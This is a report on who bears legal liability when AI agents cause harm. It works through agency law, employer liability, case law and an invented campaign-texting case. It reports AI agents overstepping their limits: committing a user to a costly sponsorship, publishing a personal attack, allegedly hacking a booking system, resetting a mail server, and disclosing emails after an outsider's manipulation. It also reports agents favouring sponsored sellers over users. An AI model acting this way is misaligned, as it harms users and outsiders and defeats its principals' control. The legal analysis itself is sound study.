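# Who answers for harm done by AI agents acting for loosely connected people and organisations

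## The parties behind an AI agent and the legal terms needed

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages or running code, with little step-by-step direction. Starting one resembles hiring an assistant, because a person hands over a task and most of the choices about how to do it. When a human assistant injures somebody while doing a task, courts have old and detailed rules for deciding whether the assistant, the person who gave the task, or both must pay. An AI agent has no money and cannot be sued, so the injured person has to seek compensation from the people and companies behind it. Usually several are involved, often strangers to one another, and each can blame someone else.

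The rules that might decide who answers for harm done by an AI agent come from different branches of law. Employers answer for employees, political parties sometimes answer for campaign workers, and commanders can answer for their troops' crimes. Judges and treaty-makers developed these rules for human subordinates, long before people could delegate tasks to software.

### How an AI agent works

An AI agent is built around a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to what it receives. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes the additions that turn a model into an agent: routines that break a large task into smaller ones, a memory for storing information, and connections to other software that let the agent search the web, read an organisation's records or make a payment. These parts run in a loop. The model produces an instruction, the connected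 software carries it out, and the result comes back as new text, which the model uses to produce the next instruction. In Kolt's example, an AI agent can run a fraudulent email campaign rather than just explain how to run one, as a chatbot can.

The AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, the background page to a survey of 30 products as they stood at the end of 2025, lists four traits that an AI agent combines to a significant degree. It runs with little human oversight, pursues broad objectives by way of subgoals, acts directly on the outside world through tools, and copes with vague instructions and new tasks. Software that runs unsupervised but lacks the other traits is not an AI agent in this sense. The ability to act on vague instructions is the trait that causes difficulty for lawyers, because neither the user who types "raise turnout" nor any engineer has chosen the message, the recipients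 or the time of sending.

An AI agent can also start other AI agents, called sub-agents, to do part of the work. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) mentions a Microsoft system in which a coordinating agent, the Orchestrator, passes jobs to other agents that browse the web, handle files and write code.

### The chain of parties

The first party is the model developer, the company that trains the underlying model. It controls what the model can do in general, which requests the model tends to refuse, and the terms on which other companies may use it. If the developer also runs the model on its own servers, it receives every request but rarely has reason to look at any particular one. It earns a fee that grows with use.

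The next party is the builder of the wrapper, a product that a third party makes around another company's model by adding instructions, tools and an interface. The builder writes the standing instructions that the model receives before the user types anything, chooses the tools, and decides which actions need a human's approval. It can also log everything the agent does. It earns money from subscriptions or licence fees, and sometimes from commissions paid by other companies, which can make the product work against its users' interests. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, imagine a shopping agent that finds the same item at $425 and at $450. It buys at the higher price because the company supplying the agent has a deal with that seller, and the user may never learn of the cheaper offer.

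AI agents are normally wrappers, meaning products built on another company's model. According to the AI Agent Index, only the leading American laboratories and Chinese developers run their own models, and most other products rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families.

The deployer is the organisation that puts the AI agent to work in its own activity. It chooses the product, decides who may use it and supplies the data. It has limited information before buying. The makers of 25 of the 30 products in the Index disclosed no internal safety results, and no information was available on outside testing for 23. The deployer benefits by saving labour or, if it is a campaign, by winning votes.

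The user is the person who types the goal. Users see what the interface shows them and can correct or cancel a task if the builder has provided a way. They cannot inspect or alter the model, the standing instructions or the safety filters, and they have no contract with most of the companies involved, as Cheong, Hua and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*. The user's agent may use sub-agents, each working with the part of the task and the tools that the agent above it has passed down. Sub-agents have no income or property, and the user may not know that they exist.

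Cheong and colleagues argue that this arrangement does not fit the law of agency, which is based on a relationship between one person who delegates and one who acts. The AI Agent Index finds that, in practice, "no single entity bears clear responsibility". That finding describes the industry and does not bind a judge. Courts are used to accidents that several parties helped cause, and they do order someone to pay.

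### An invented case

The following case is invented. A state political party wants its volunteers to reach more voters before an election. It licenses a texting assistant from a vendor, which built the assistant on another company's model. The party loads its list of voters' phone numbers and gives its volunteers free access. A volunteer tells the assistant to raise turnout for the party's candidate. The assistant draws up a plan and starts a sub-agent to write and send the messages. The sub-agent texts 40,000 voters in the party's name, urges them to vote for the candidate, and gives them a polling date one day too late. Some of them arrive to vote after the election is over. No person typed the wrong date or read the message before it went out, and the candidate had never heard of the assistant.

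Does the volunteer answer for this, or the candidate, the party, the vendor or the model developer?

The case is plausible. Companies already train bots to sound like political candidates and to hold text conversations with thousands of voters at once, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). Aaron Sheeks, the head of one such company, Akillion, told NPR that many of its clients were running for office, and described the product as "a trained AI employee". CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) found campaigns using AI texting to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. People who receive such messages may not know that an AI wrote them, since most of the agents in the *2025 AI Agent Index* do not by default disclose to outsiders that they are AI.

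*Maricopa County election phone line had wrong election date* (Murray 2026) reports that in October 2026 an automated phone line at the office of Justin Heap, the recorder of Maricopa County, Arizona, listed the wrong date for Election Day. That line belonged to one public office, whereas five parties are behind the message in the invented case.

### Principal and legal agent

The usual American legal definition of agency is in §1.01 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of judge-made law that is not binding in itself but that courts and legislatures widely treat as authoritative. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as the relationship that arises when one person, the principal, shows assent that another person shall act "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control", and the other person agrees to do so.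 This report calls that other person a legal agent, to distinguish them from an AI agent. The relationship is fiduciary, which means that the legal agent must put the principal's interests first. The definition does not require payment, so a volunteer can be a legal agent.

Control, in this definition, means that the principal keeps the ability to assess the agent's work, give instructions and end the relationship, according to the official comment that Desai and Riedl quote. It does not require constant supervision. A manager who tells an assistant to get a document to a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning, without saying how, is still in control, and the assistant who then picks a courier is still a legal agent. English law differs in detail, but DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* describes the basic doctrines as similar across the common-law countries.

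Under the Restatement, the texting assistant could not itself be the party's legal agent. Only a "person" can be a principal or a legal agent, and §1.04 limits that word to individuals, organisations, governments and other entities that can hold rights and owe obligations. The comment to that section classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". DeMott, the Restatement's Reporter (its chief drafter), compared such a program to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. If it malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user foresaw, the consequences under agency law are the same as for any other faulty machine.

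The comment dates from 2006 and qualifies its sentence about computer programs with the opening words "at present". Kolt notes this hedge and adds that the drafters cited only one article in support and left out writers who disagreed. Matthew Scherer, a later critic, argues that agency law was made for intelligent subordinates who use their discretion and sometimes defy instructions, a description that fits AI agents fairly well. Desai and Riedl reply that software cannot agree to anything, and that much of agency law works by threatening the legal agent with lawsuits and lost pay, which has no effect on a program. Cheong and colleagues add that an AI agent has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose.

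The sceptics have the stronger argument for now, because calling the assistant a legal agent would only give the 40,000 voters another defendant, one with no money. But the typewriter comparison is also weak, because a typewriter has one user. Here the volunteer typed the goal, the party supplied the assistant and the phone numbers, and the vendor wrote the standing instructions. Any of them might be the person who "uses" the program. The comment leaves open which one it is, and whether that user was in turn somebody else's legal agent, as the volunteer may have been the party's. A court would need to answer these two separate questions.

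### Kinds of liability

Direct liability is liability for one's own fault. H2O's *Tort Liability* (2024), a teaching text, gives the example of a shop that hires someone to deliver pizza whom it knows likes to drive blindfolded. The shop is liable for any car the driver hits, because it chose the driver carelessly. Careless training, instruction or supervision also creates direct liability. So does ordering the wrongful act or giving instructions that one knows will hurt somebody, according to Lumen Learning's textbook chapter on the subject.

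Vicarious liability is liability for someone else's wrong because of one's relationship to the wrongdoer, even without any fault of one's own. Suppose the shop hired a good driver, checked the licence and gave proper training, but the driver ran a red light on a delivery and broke a cyclist's leg. The shop is still liable, because employers answer for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work. The driver is liable too, so the cyclist can sue both, and at least one of them probably has insurance.

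Both examples concern civil liability, where the injured person sues, usually for money, and in most cases has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes the accused, must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and can punish with fines or prison. If the delivery driver was drunk, the cyclist can sue over the hospital bill and a prosecutor can separately charge the driver with drunk driving. The shop may have to pay the hospital bill, but its owner does not go to prison for the driver's drinking if the owner had no part in it. Criminal courts usually require proof of what the accused personally did and knew, so a doctrine that makes the party pay for the wrong date would not by itself make anyone in the party a criminal.

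### Loosely affiliated principals

Few parties in the invented case resemble the owner of a pizza shop. A loosely affiliated principal is a party that benefits from an agent's work, or lends the agent its name or tools, without employing the agent or directing its daily acts. "Principal" here has a broader meaning than in §1.01. The term describes a party's position in the chain, and a party in that position may owe nothing.

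We can judge how closely a party is connected to the agent by asking who selects it, who can stop it, who benefits, and whose name it uses. The facts of the invented case follow.

| Party | Selected the agent? | Can stop it? | Benefits? | Name on the texts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | No, used what the party supplied | Yes, by cancelling the task while it runs | No pay, but wants the candidate to win | No |
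| Candidate | No | Only by asking the party | Votes | Yes, as the person to vote for |
| State party | Yes, chose the vendor's product | Yes, by closing the volunteer's account | Votes, and cheaper campaigning | Yes, as the sender |
| Vendor | Yes, built the assistant and chose the model | Yes, by switching the assistant off | Licence fee | No |
| Model developer | No, sold access to the model | Yes, by cutting off the vendor and all the vendor's customers | Fee for use | No |

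Selection matters because a person who chooses carelessly is at fault for that choice, as with the blindfolded driver. It is also the hardest idea to apply to sub-agents. The party chose a vendor and the vendor chose a model, but no person chose the sub-agent that sent the texts.

The Restatement's concept of control includes the power to stop an agent, and with software it can be hard to tell who has that power. Kolt notes that halting an AI agent may also require halting its sub-agents, and Cheong and colleagues describe an incident in which an AI agent started background processes with no condition for ending them. A right to stop the agent also helps little if the party holding it doesn't learn of the texts until the next morning.

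Benefit alone does not create agency, though it is an obvious moral reason to hold someone responsible. Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law* bases its account of the whole subject on the idea that people who choose to act through agents should not escape the consequences of that choice. But hardly anyone signs a contract without hoping to gain from it, as DeMott remarks. In *Batzel v. Smith*, decided by a federal appeals court in 2003, a woman sued over an internet posting that said she owned paintings looted in the Second World War. One defendant was a commercial sponsor that had given the website's operator $8,000. Every judge agreed that the sponsor was not liable for the operator's acts, because the sponsorship agreement gave it no right to control what the operator published.

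A name can also tie a party to an agent by leading outsiders to believe that the agent has authority. DeMott describes the case of Albert Arillotta, who held no position at the company Recovery Express but had an email address there. Arillotta wrote to the railway company CSX about buying old railcars for scrap, took the cars away, and paid with a cheque for $115,757.36 that bounced. CSX sued Recovery Express, and a federal court in Massachusetts ruled against CSX in 2006. The court held that an email address shows some connection with a company but not what its holder may commit the company to, and the judge observed that otherwise even the night watchman could sign contracts for the firm.

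## Employers, contractors and the limits of the job

The rule that makes the pizza shop pay for a well-chosen driver's mistake is called respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer". The American Law Institute lists three conditions for it in §7.07 of the Restatement. The wrongdoer must be the defendant's employee. The employee must have committed a tort, a civil wrong such as carelessly injuring a stranger. The tort must also fall within the scope of employment, meaning the acts, connected with the assigned work, for which an employer answers. If any condition is not met, the victim can sue only the worker, unless they can prove that the employer was also at fault.

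Under this rule, a legal agent is an employee if the principal decides how the agent works or has the right to. The work can be unpaid, so a campaign's volunteers can be its employees. Software cannot be an employee because a legal agent must be a person, so the rule as written does not cover the texting assistant. But judges often extend old rules by analogy, and whether they should extend this one depends on why it exists.

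### Why employers pay

The rule has always had critics. Dalley notes that Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, thought it contrary to common sense. The California Supreme Court defended it in *Mary M. v. City of Los Angeles* (1991) on three grounds: it gives employers a reason to prevent further wrongs, it makes victims more likely to be compensated, and it puts the loss on those who benefit from the activity.

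None of these grounds is enough alone. Employers control their staff and can train them to be careful, but they also pay for accidents that no training could have prevented. They tend to have more money than their staff, but so do many bystanders, and Lord Reed said in *Cox v Ministry of Justice* (UK Supreme Court, 2016) that wealth is not in itself a reason for liability. Benefit is not enough either, since the sponsor in *Batzel* hoped to gain from the website and owed nothing.

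Dalley argues that whoever gains from hiring others should also bear the foreseeable costs. A person working alone can do only so much business and cause only so much harm. Hiring others increases both, partly because more work gets done and partly because, in Dalley's view, agents are more likely than owners to commit torts.

Dalley uses "foreseeable" to mean harm that an activity will produce in the long run despite everyone's precautions. In an ordinary negligence case, the court instead asks whether a sensible person would have noticed a danger and guarded against it. A firm with 500 delivery vans cannot predict which driver will crash next year, but it can be fairly sure that one will. Dalley would make a hotel pay when its maintenance staff steal from the rooms, because their work gives them the opportunity. An insurance office would not have to pay for a sexual assault by one of its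 clerks, because the job did not make the assault more likely.

Dalley was writing in 2011 about human agents, but described agency as a technology that extends what a person can do, and the argument carries over easily to AI agents. An organisation that has software write thousands of messages can predict that some will contain mistakes, though not which ones, and it saves the wages of the people who would otherwise have written the messages.

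### Employees and independent contractors

The rule does not ordinarily cover independent contractors, who are hired for a result and control how they do the work. In an example from Lumen Learning, a householder who calls a plumber to repair a leak is not liable if the plumber causes a traffic accident while rushing there.

American courts separate employees from contractors mainly by the control test. Under this test, a worker is an employee if the hirer controlled the manner and means of the work or had the right to, even if the hirer hardly ever used that right. Dalley describes an illustration from the Restatement in which a company's board learns that its chief executive has poor eyesight and orders the executive to use a driver on company business. Boards seldom give such orders, but the chief executive is an employee because the board has the power to give them.

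Dalley finds this example strained and thinks control matters only as evidence of whose business the work belongs to. Plumbers have their own vans, tools and customers, and bear the risks of their trade. The householder has also given up some of an employer's advantages. They cannot summon the plumber at will, and if the plumber learns to work faster, most of the gain goes to the plumber.

Hiring a contractor does not protect a hirer who chose or supervised the contractor carelessly. Under §7.05, as H2O summarises it, the hirer is directly liable for that carelessness, so the victim has to prove what a careful hirer would have done differently.

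Some duties are also non-delegable, which means that a person who hires a contractor to carry them out remains liable if the contractor does it badly. In *Woodland v Swimming Teachers Association* (2013), a ten-year-old girl suffered a severe brain injury in a school swimming lesson run by an outside contractor. The UK Supreme Court held that the education authority would be liable if the contractor's staff had been careless. The duty applied because the school had taken charge of a child who depended on it and had then handed part of its job to someone else.

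Dangerous work is a further exception. In *Honeywill and Stein v Larkin Brothers* (1934), a firm hired photographers to take pictures inside a cinema. They lit the room by burning magnesium powder and set fire to the curtains, and the English Court of Appeal held the firm liable to the cinema's owners. In *Biffa Waste Services v Maschinenfabrik Ernst Hese* (2008), the same court confined the exception to work that is exceptionally dangerous whatever precautions people take. American courts make a similar exception for jobs such as blasting, where the danger is part of the work. An AI agent that sends text messages is not doing that kind of work, but one that controls industrial machinery might come closer.

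### Relations that resemble employment

Many people work for an organisation without an employment contract. English judges have had to decide whether organisations are liable for harm done by such people, including monks, prisoners and church elders.

In *Various Claimants v Catholic Child Welfare Society* (2012), usually known as the *Christian Brothers* case, former pupils of a residential school for boys in Yorkshire alleged that members of a Catholic order who taught there had abused them. The school's managers formally employed the brothers, who were tied to the order by a vow. The UK Supreme Court still held the order vicariously liable, along with the managers. The order had sent the brothers to teach, its rules governed their conduct, their teaching served its mission, and they gave it their earnings. Lawyers now call such a relationship "akin to employment".

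The court divided the inquiry into two stages. A judge first decides whether the relationship between the defendant and the wrongdoer is enough like employment, and then whether the wrong is closely enough connected with that relationship. In *Cox*, the court used this approach to hold the Ministry of Justice liable after a prisoner working in a prison kitchen dropped a sack of rice on the catering manager.

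*Barclays Bank v Various Claimants* (2020) stopped the expansion of vicarious liability. The bank had sent job applicants to a doctor, Gordon Bates, for medical examinations, and 126 people alleged that he had sexually assaulted them. The bank arranged the appointments and supplied the form. But Bates received a fee for each report, could refuse work, had other patients and clients, and carried his own insurance. The UK Supreme Court held that he was in business for himself, so the bank was not vicariously liable.

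In *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB* (2023), the claimant failed at the later stage. An elder had raped a member of the congregation at the elder's home. The court accepted that an elder's relationship to the congregation is akin to employment, but it found for the congregation because the elder was not carrying out any of an elder's duties at the time and had exploited a close friendship with the victim.

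In *Bird v DP (a pseudonym)* (2024), six of the seven judges of the High Court of Australia held that vicarious liability should not extend to relations akin to employment, as Foster (2024) reported in *HCA on Vicarious Liability of bishop for priests*. The case concerned a diocese whose assistant priest had abused a child while carrying out pastoral duties. Nobody disputed that the priest was not an employee. The court also rejected the argument that control or the creation of risk is a reason to impose vicarious liability, according to Lander & Rogers' *The High Court affirms vicarious liability is limited to employment relationships*. Crown Law's *Bird v DP (A Pseudonym) [2024] HCA 41* lists volunteers among those whose wrongs the doctrine no longer covers.

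*Caging the Bird* (Giliker, 2025) calls the result a "radical split" from England and Canada. New Zealand, Ireland and Singapore side with England, according to *Vicarious Liability Hits a Dead End Down Under* (University of Oxford Faculty of Law, 2025).

Fifteen months after *Bird*, in *AA v The Trustees of the Roman Catholic Church* (2026), the High Court of Australia held a diocese liable under a non-delegable duty for a priest's assault on a child in 1969. Colin Biggers & Paisley (2026) report that the judges divided five to two. K&L Gates' *AA v The Trustees of the Roman Catholic Church* (2026) explains that the duty can cover a deliberate wrong by someone who is not an employee, if the harm was reasonably foreseeable and the institution had assumed responsibility for the child's safety. An Australian organisation that uses volunteers, or software, therefore faces less risk of vicarious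 liability than an English one, but it may still be liable under a non-delegable duty if it has taken someone into its care.

### Detours and frolics

Employers do not answer for everything their employees do. In *Joel v Morison* (1834), an English judge told a jury that a master must pay if his cart driver took a detour while on the master's business, but not if the driver was on "a frolic of his own". Courts still use "detour" for a small deviation within the job and "frolic" for a departure from it. The line has been hard to draw, and Dalley reports that some courts asked whether a driver was heading towards the workplace or away from it.

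The modern American test in §7.07 depends on control and purpose. An act is outside the scope of employment if it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. The Arizona Supreme Court adopted this approach in *Engler v Gulf Interstate* (2012), where an employee on an out-of-town assignment injured someone while driving back from dinner. The employer was not liable because it did not control the employee's evening or benefit from it.

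An employer may still have to answer for an employee who does the assigned job badly, or even dishonestly. Cheong and colleagues cite a case in which an employer answered for an employee's lies to prospective customers, because talking to customers was part of the job.

English law reaches similar results. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), an auditor with a grudge against the supermarket published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues. The auditor had received the data to pass on to the supermarket's outside accountants. The UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket was not liable to the colleagues, because the auditor was pursuing a personal vendetta.

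Some American courts look at risk instead of purpose. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken Coast Guard sailor, returning at night to a ship in dry dock, turned some wheels on the dock wall, letting in water that damaged the ship and the dock. He was not trying to do anything for the Coast Guard, but a federal appeals court still held the government liable because it was foreseeable that sailors crossing a dock would do some damage to it.

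### Employee, contractor or tool

Under the Restatement's comment on computer programs, an AI agent is a tool. A court that instead reasoned by analogy with human workers would have to decide which kind of worker the agent resembles.

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, chooses the independent contractor as the model for an AI agent. A user who types "arrange a speaking slot" sets the goal and leaves the agent to decide whom to contact and what terms to propose. Yao infers that the user should not automatically be liable if those choices cause harm, and that liability should instead fall on the developer or deployer that gave the agent its powers without limiting them.

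One weakness of the comparison is that Yao looks at how much control the user actually exercised, while §7.07 also counts the right to control. An organisation that deploys an AI agent can usually tell it how to work, take away its tools, require approval before each message, and switch it off. A householder doesn't have these powers over a plumber. Ignoring unused control would also let a deployer reduce its liability by supervising less, a danger Kolt points out.

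The agent also looks nothing like a separate business. Bates had other clients, charged a fee for each report and had insurance, while a texting assistant has no income, insurance or trade of its own. The contractor rule is tolerable for victims because they can sue the contractor, but they could not sue the agent.

For a deployer, the nearest human equivalent of an AI agent is an employee. The vendor is the independent contractor, a company with its own staff, customers and bank account. People easily confuse the vendor with its product because they use one name for both. A private user has less control than a deployer and may be unable to see or change the agent's standing instructions, so calling that person the agent's employer would be hard to justify.

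### When an AI agent strays from its task

Yao tries to apply the law of detours and frolics to software. The framework draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who analysed how people act together by fitting their plans to one another. Yao distinguishes three patterns of interaction between a person and an AI system, and divides one, collaborative planning, by who does the planning.

| Pattern | Example | Human comparison | Who should answer, in Yao's view |
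|---|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use | A person uses a calculator or search engine | None needed | The maker, if the tool was defective |
| Collaborative planning: the person sets the goal, the AI agent picks the means | An agent asked to arrange meetings agrees to pay for a sponsorship | Independent contractor | The developer or deployer that set no limits; also the user, if the user knowingly gave it power to spend |
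| Collaborative planning: the AI system advises, the person acts | Lawyers file a brief citing cases that ChatGPT invented | Professional relying on a consultant | The professional who skipped the checks, or the developer that hid the uncertainty |
| Autonomous drift | A companion chatbot turns by itself to encouraging self-harm | Employee on a frolic | The developer, for a defective product |

The sponsorship example comes from a *New York Times* report of March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a talk, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and committed Heyneman to a sponsorship costing about $31,000 (24,000 Swiss francs). He could not afford it, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

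To sort such cases, Yao would have the court read the agent's log and ask four questions about the step that did the harm:

- Had a person set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the agent's permissions?
- Did the agent cross a high-risk line, for instance by doing something irreversible or affecting outsiders, without asking for confirmation?

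A case counts as collaborative planning if a chain leads from a goal to the step the agent took, even if nobody authorised that step. It counts as drift if the chain is missing or the agent has taken up a new final aim. The sponsorship was therefore a bad way of pursuing the goal Heyneman had set, not a frolic.

One incident can contain more than one pattern. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had written and published a personal attack on them after they rejected its contribution. The agent's operator had told it to find bugs, propose fixes and blog about the work. Yao classes the delegation as collaborative planning and the writing of the attack as a shift towards drift. The publication raises a separate question about why the software let the agent publish without asking.

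Yao's treatment of drift is the most doubtful part of the scheme. An employee on a frolic is pursuing a purpose of their own, such as dinner or revenge. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin, who wrote in 2000 that a computer "will not embark on a frolic of its own", but warns that her remark predates today's AI agents. Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that these agents pursue anything like self-interest. Cheong and colleagues observe that AI agents do not get drunk or tired or have personal motives, which are the usual signs that a worker has stepped outside the job.

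If only a private purpose can take an act outside the scope of employment, nearly everything an AI agent does stays within it, and the deployer is liable. The *Bushey* approach gives much the same result, because straying from the task is a typical risk of using AI agents. Yao reaches the opposite result, that the user's liability "detaches entirely" once the agent drifts. That makes sense for the user of a companion chatbot, who is normally the victim. It makes much less sense for an organisation that deploys an agent to deal with strangers, because the organisation would not be liable for the agent's worst failures.

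Yao notes that a 2025 California statute, AB 316, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomous operation alone as a defence.

An agent that an outsider has taken over comes closer to a true frolic, because it is serving a stranger's purpose. Cheong and colleagues describe agents that disclosed 124 emails, some with bank and medical details, after someone other than the owner presented the request as urgent. The owner might still be directly liable for giving the agents access to the emails without better safeguards.

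### Kolt and the "not ready" objections

Kolt uses agency law as an "analytic lens" and does not propose that courts apply it to AI agents directly. One of Kolt's examples is an instruction to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months, starting with $100,000. It does not specify what to sell, to whom, or how. Human agents often get vague instructions too, and the law requires them to interpret the words reasonably, in light of what the principal wants, and sometimes to ask for clarification. Kolt thinks designers of AI agents should learn from these rules.

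Cheong and colleagues reply that AI agents are "not ready to be Agents", partly because of the number of parties who shape an agent's behaviour. That is a good objection to calling any one of them the principal, but not to making more than one of them pay. The Restatement allows several principals to appoint an agent together, and in *Christian Brothers* two organisations answered for the same teachers. The parties behind an AI agent have usually not appointed it together, so a court needs some other way to choose among them. Kolt suggests looking at who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it.

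They also argue, with substantial evidence, that AI agents cannot perform a legal agent's duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. In a test of 23 language models, most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. The amount of text a model processes can vary thirtyfold between runs of the same coding task, so an agent cannot tell its user beforehand what a job will cost. One agent reset an entire mail server to delete a single email.

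These failures matter a great deal to the person relying on the agent but less to an injured outsider, because a legal agent owes these duties to the principal, and an employer is still liable for the wrongs of a disloyal or incompetent employee. Kolt treats the same failures as problems for designers to solve, and says that teaching an AI agent loyalty is, on some level, the alignment problem of building AI that reliably pursues the goals people intend.

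Kolt shares their doubt that penalties can deter an AI agent. But respondeat superior has never depended on deterring the employee. Many employees could not pay a large judgment either, which is one reason the law lets victims sue the employer.

Proof is a harder problem because, as Cheong and colleagues point out, an outsider without internal records cannot tell whether a harmful output resulted from poor testing, a known risk that the company ignored, or a deliberate compromise. If courts extended vicarious liability to AI agents, the victim would not have to show which of the employer's decisions was at fault. For cases that still depend on logs, Yao proposes that courts hold gaps in them against whichever company controlled the logging.

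A court could apply the basic test in §7.07, whether the worker was doing assigned work, to software by comparing the task it was given with what it did. Cheong and colleagues say that respondeat superior "does not fit" because courts define the scope of employment by human failings. That is true of the cases about drink and personal errands, but the basic test doesn't depend on such failings.

The two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Neither thinks that an AI agent is a legal agent today. Cheong and colleagues accept the idea behind respondeat superior, that liability should rest with whoever is best placed to manage the risk. Kolt's discussion of a liability regime draws on the rule about careless selection, training and supervision, which does not require the AI agent to be anyone's employee. But Kolt doubts whether the law should keep limiting liability to foreseeable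 harm when AI agents are so unpredictable. Dalley's long-run sense of "foreseeable" would remove much of that difficulty, because a deployer can foresee that errors will happen without foreseeing any particular one.

### The wrong polling date

In the invented case, respondeat superior as it stands makes nobody liable for the assistant's mistake, because it covers only human employees. The party is liable if a member of its staff carelessly gave volunteers a mass-texting tool with no approval step, and the vendor is liable if one of its engineers carelessly left out any check on election dates. The voters would have to prove the carelessness in each case.

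The candidate employed nobody in this story. The model developer is responsible for its own staff but had no right to direct the campaign's work. The volunteer also employed no one, and typed only a lawful and fairly ordinary goal.

The party is not vicariously liable for the vendor, which is an independent contractor. None of the exceptions clearly changes that. Texting is not the kind of dangerous work the exception covers, and the party had not taken the voters into its care as a school does its pupils. The voters' best argument is that the party chose the vendor carelessly. The party would have to explain what it asked the vendor about testing before letting the product text 40,000 people.

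A court willing to treat the assistant like an employee would treat the party as its employer, because the party selected the assistant, supplied the phone numbers and could close the accounts. Under Yao's questions, sending the texts was within the scope of the assistant's job and not a frolic, because a person had set a goal, the messages were a means to it, and the assistant was there to send them. The assistant also crossed a high-risk line without asking anyone, which Yao would count against the vendor and the party. A human campaign worker who sent out the wrong date would have been doing the assigned job badly, and the party would have to answer for any tort the worker had committed. Whether a mistake by software can be a tort at all is a separate question.

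## When no person did anything wrong

An Australian user asked an AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another customer from the class, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). The request was an ordinary one. Suppose that the companies behind the agent had also tested it sensibly and had no reason to expect a break-in. A defence lawyer could then argue that nobody owes the other customer anything:

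1. A party is vicariously liable only if its agent has committed a wrong.
2. Only a person can commit a wrong.
3. An AI agent is not a person.
4. No human being intended the harm or was careless.

The first three claims together rule out vicarious liability, and the last rules out direct liability. But strict liability requires no fault by anyone. A tiger cannot commit a wrong, yet its keeper must pay if it mauls a visitor, even if the keeper had locked the cage. The argument also assumes that no strict rule covers the AI agent. Leaving aside the law on defective products, that is generally true today of software that books classes or sends texts.

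### The responsibility gap

Philosophers noticed this problem before AI agents were on sale. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that we hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible because they can predict and control what it does. That justification is weaker for a machine that learns from experience, because its behaviour comes to depend on rules nobody wrote. Matthias concluded that society must either do without such machines or accept that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of the harm they do.

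Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, compares conventional software to a vending machine, where a coin and a button always produce a drink, and contrasts it with a modern spam filter. The filter learns its own rules from examples of good and bad emails, so its developers may be unable to predict how it will classify a new email.

Matthias's argument is strongest as a claim about blame. Courts often make people pay without blaming them, as with the owner of the pizza shop whose carefully chosen driver runs a red light. In *Vicarious liability: a solution to a problem of AI responsibility?* (2022), Daniela Glavaničová and Matteo Pascucci suggest applying this idea to AI by making manufacturers vicariously liable for their systems. They offer a narrow version that could fit into existing law and a broader one that would need legal reform.

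In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), Mihailis Diamantis proposes treating an algorithm as a company's employee if the company has substantial control over it and gets substantial benefits from it. The company would then answer for the algorithm's acts as if a human employee had done them. Diamantis warns that companies can otherwise reduce their liability by replacing staff with software.

### Judging conduct without a mind

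Under §7.07, an employer is vicariously liable only if the worker did something wrongful, but the victim need not be able to sue the worker for it. In *Schubert v. August Schubert Wagon Co.* (1928), a man driving for his employer injured his own wife. New York law at the time did not let a wife sue her husband for carelessness. The state's highest court still held the employer liable, because the husband had driven carelessly even though he was immune from suit. So the fact that nobody can sue an AI agent does not by itself rule out vicarious liability.

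Whether software can do anything wrongful depends on the kind of wrong. Fraud requires the speaker to know that a statement is false or not care whether it is true, while negligence doesn't require any state of mind. In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), an English farmer ignored warnings that his haystack might catch fire. It did, and the fire spread and destroyed a neighbour's cottages. The farmer argued that he had followed his own best judgment, but the court held him to the standard of a prudent person, however poor his judgment was.

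A court could apply such a test to an AI agent without deciding whether the agent thinks. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose something close to this in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They argue that because AI programs have no intentions, the law should judge what the programs do by objective standards and attribute the conduct to the people and companies that design and use them. They also argue that nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they used software in place of a human agent.

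This is a good answer to the claim that only a person can commit a wrong, because the wrong would belong to a person who acted through the software. But it is still a proposal, and it leaves the court to choose a standard of comparison. A careful human would never invent a court case, so by a human standard every invented citation is negligent. If the court compares the program with other good programs, a mistake that all of them make might not be negligent. The human standard seems better for work that people used to do, since strangers should not have less protection because an organisation has automated a job. It works less well for tasks that no human could do, such as checking a million transactions in a second.

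In *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020), Anat Lior uses the comparison with employment to argue for strict liability. Lior treats an AI system as an agent and the people behind it as its principals, who would answer for the harm it does however careful they had been. Victims would then not have to argue over what a reasonable program does. But the analogy supports only part of this result. If the pizza driver drives perfectly and a child runs into the road, the shop owes nothing, because the driver has committed no tort. Holding principals liable for every harm an AI agent causes would be stricter than the rule for employers, and needs some other justification. One candidate is Dalley's principle that those who gain from acting through others should bear the foreseeable costs.

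The remaining claim, that the software is not a person, is true under the Restatement. A legislature could change this, since companies are legal persons and have no minds either. Herbosch cites a proposal by the legal scholar Alicia Lai to make AI systems legal persons. That would help victims only if the law also required someone to fund or insure the new person.

### Whether ordinary negligence is enough

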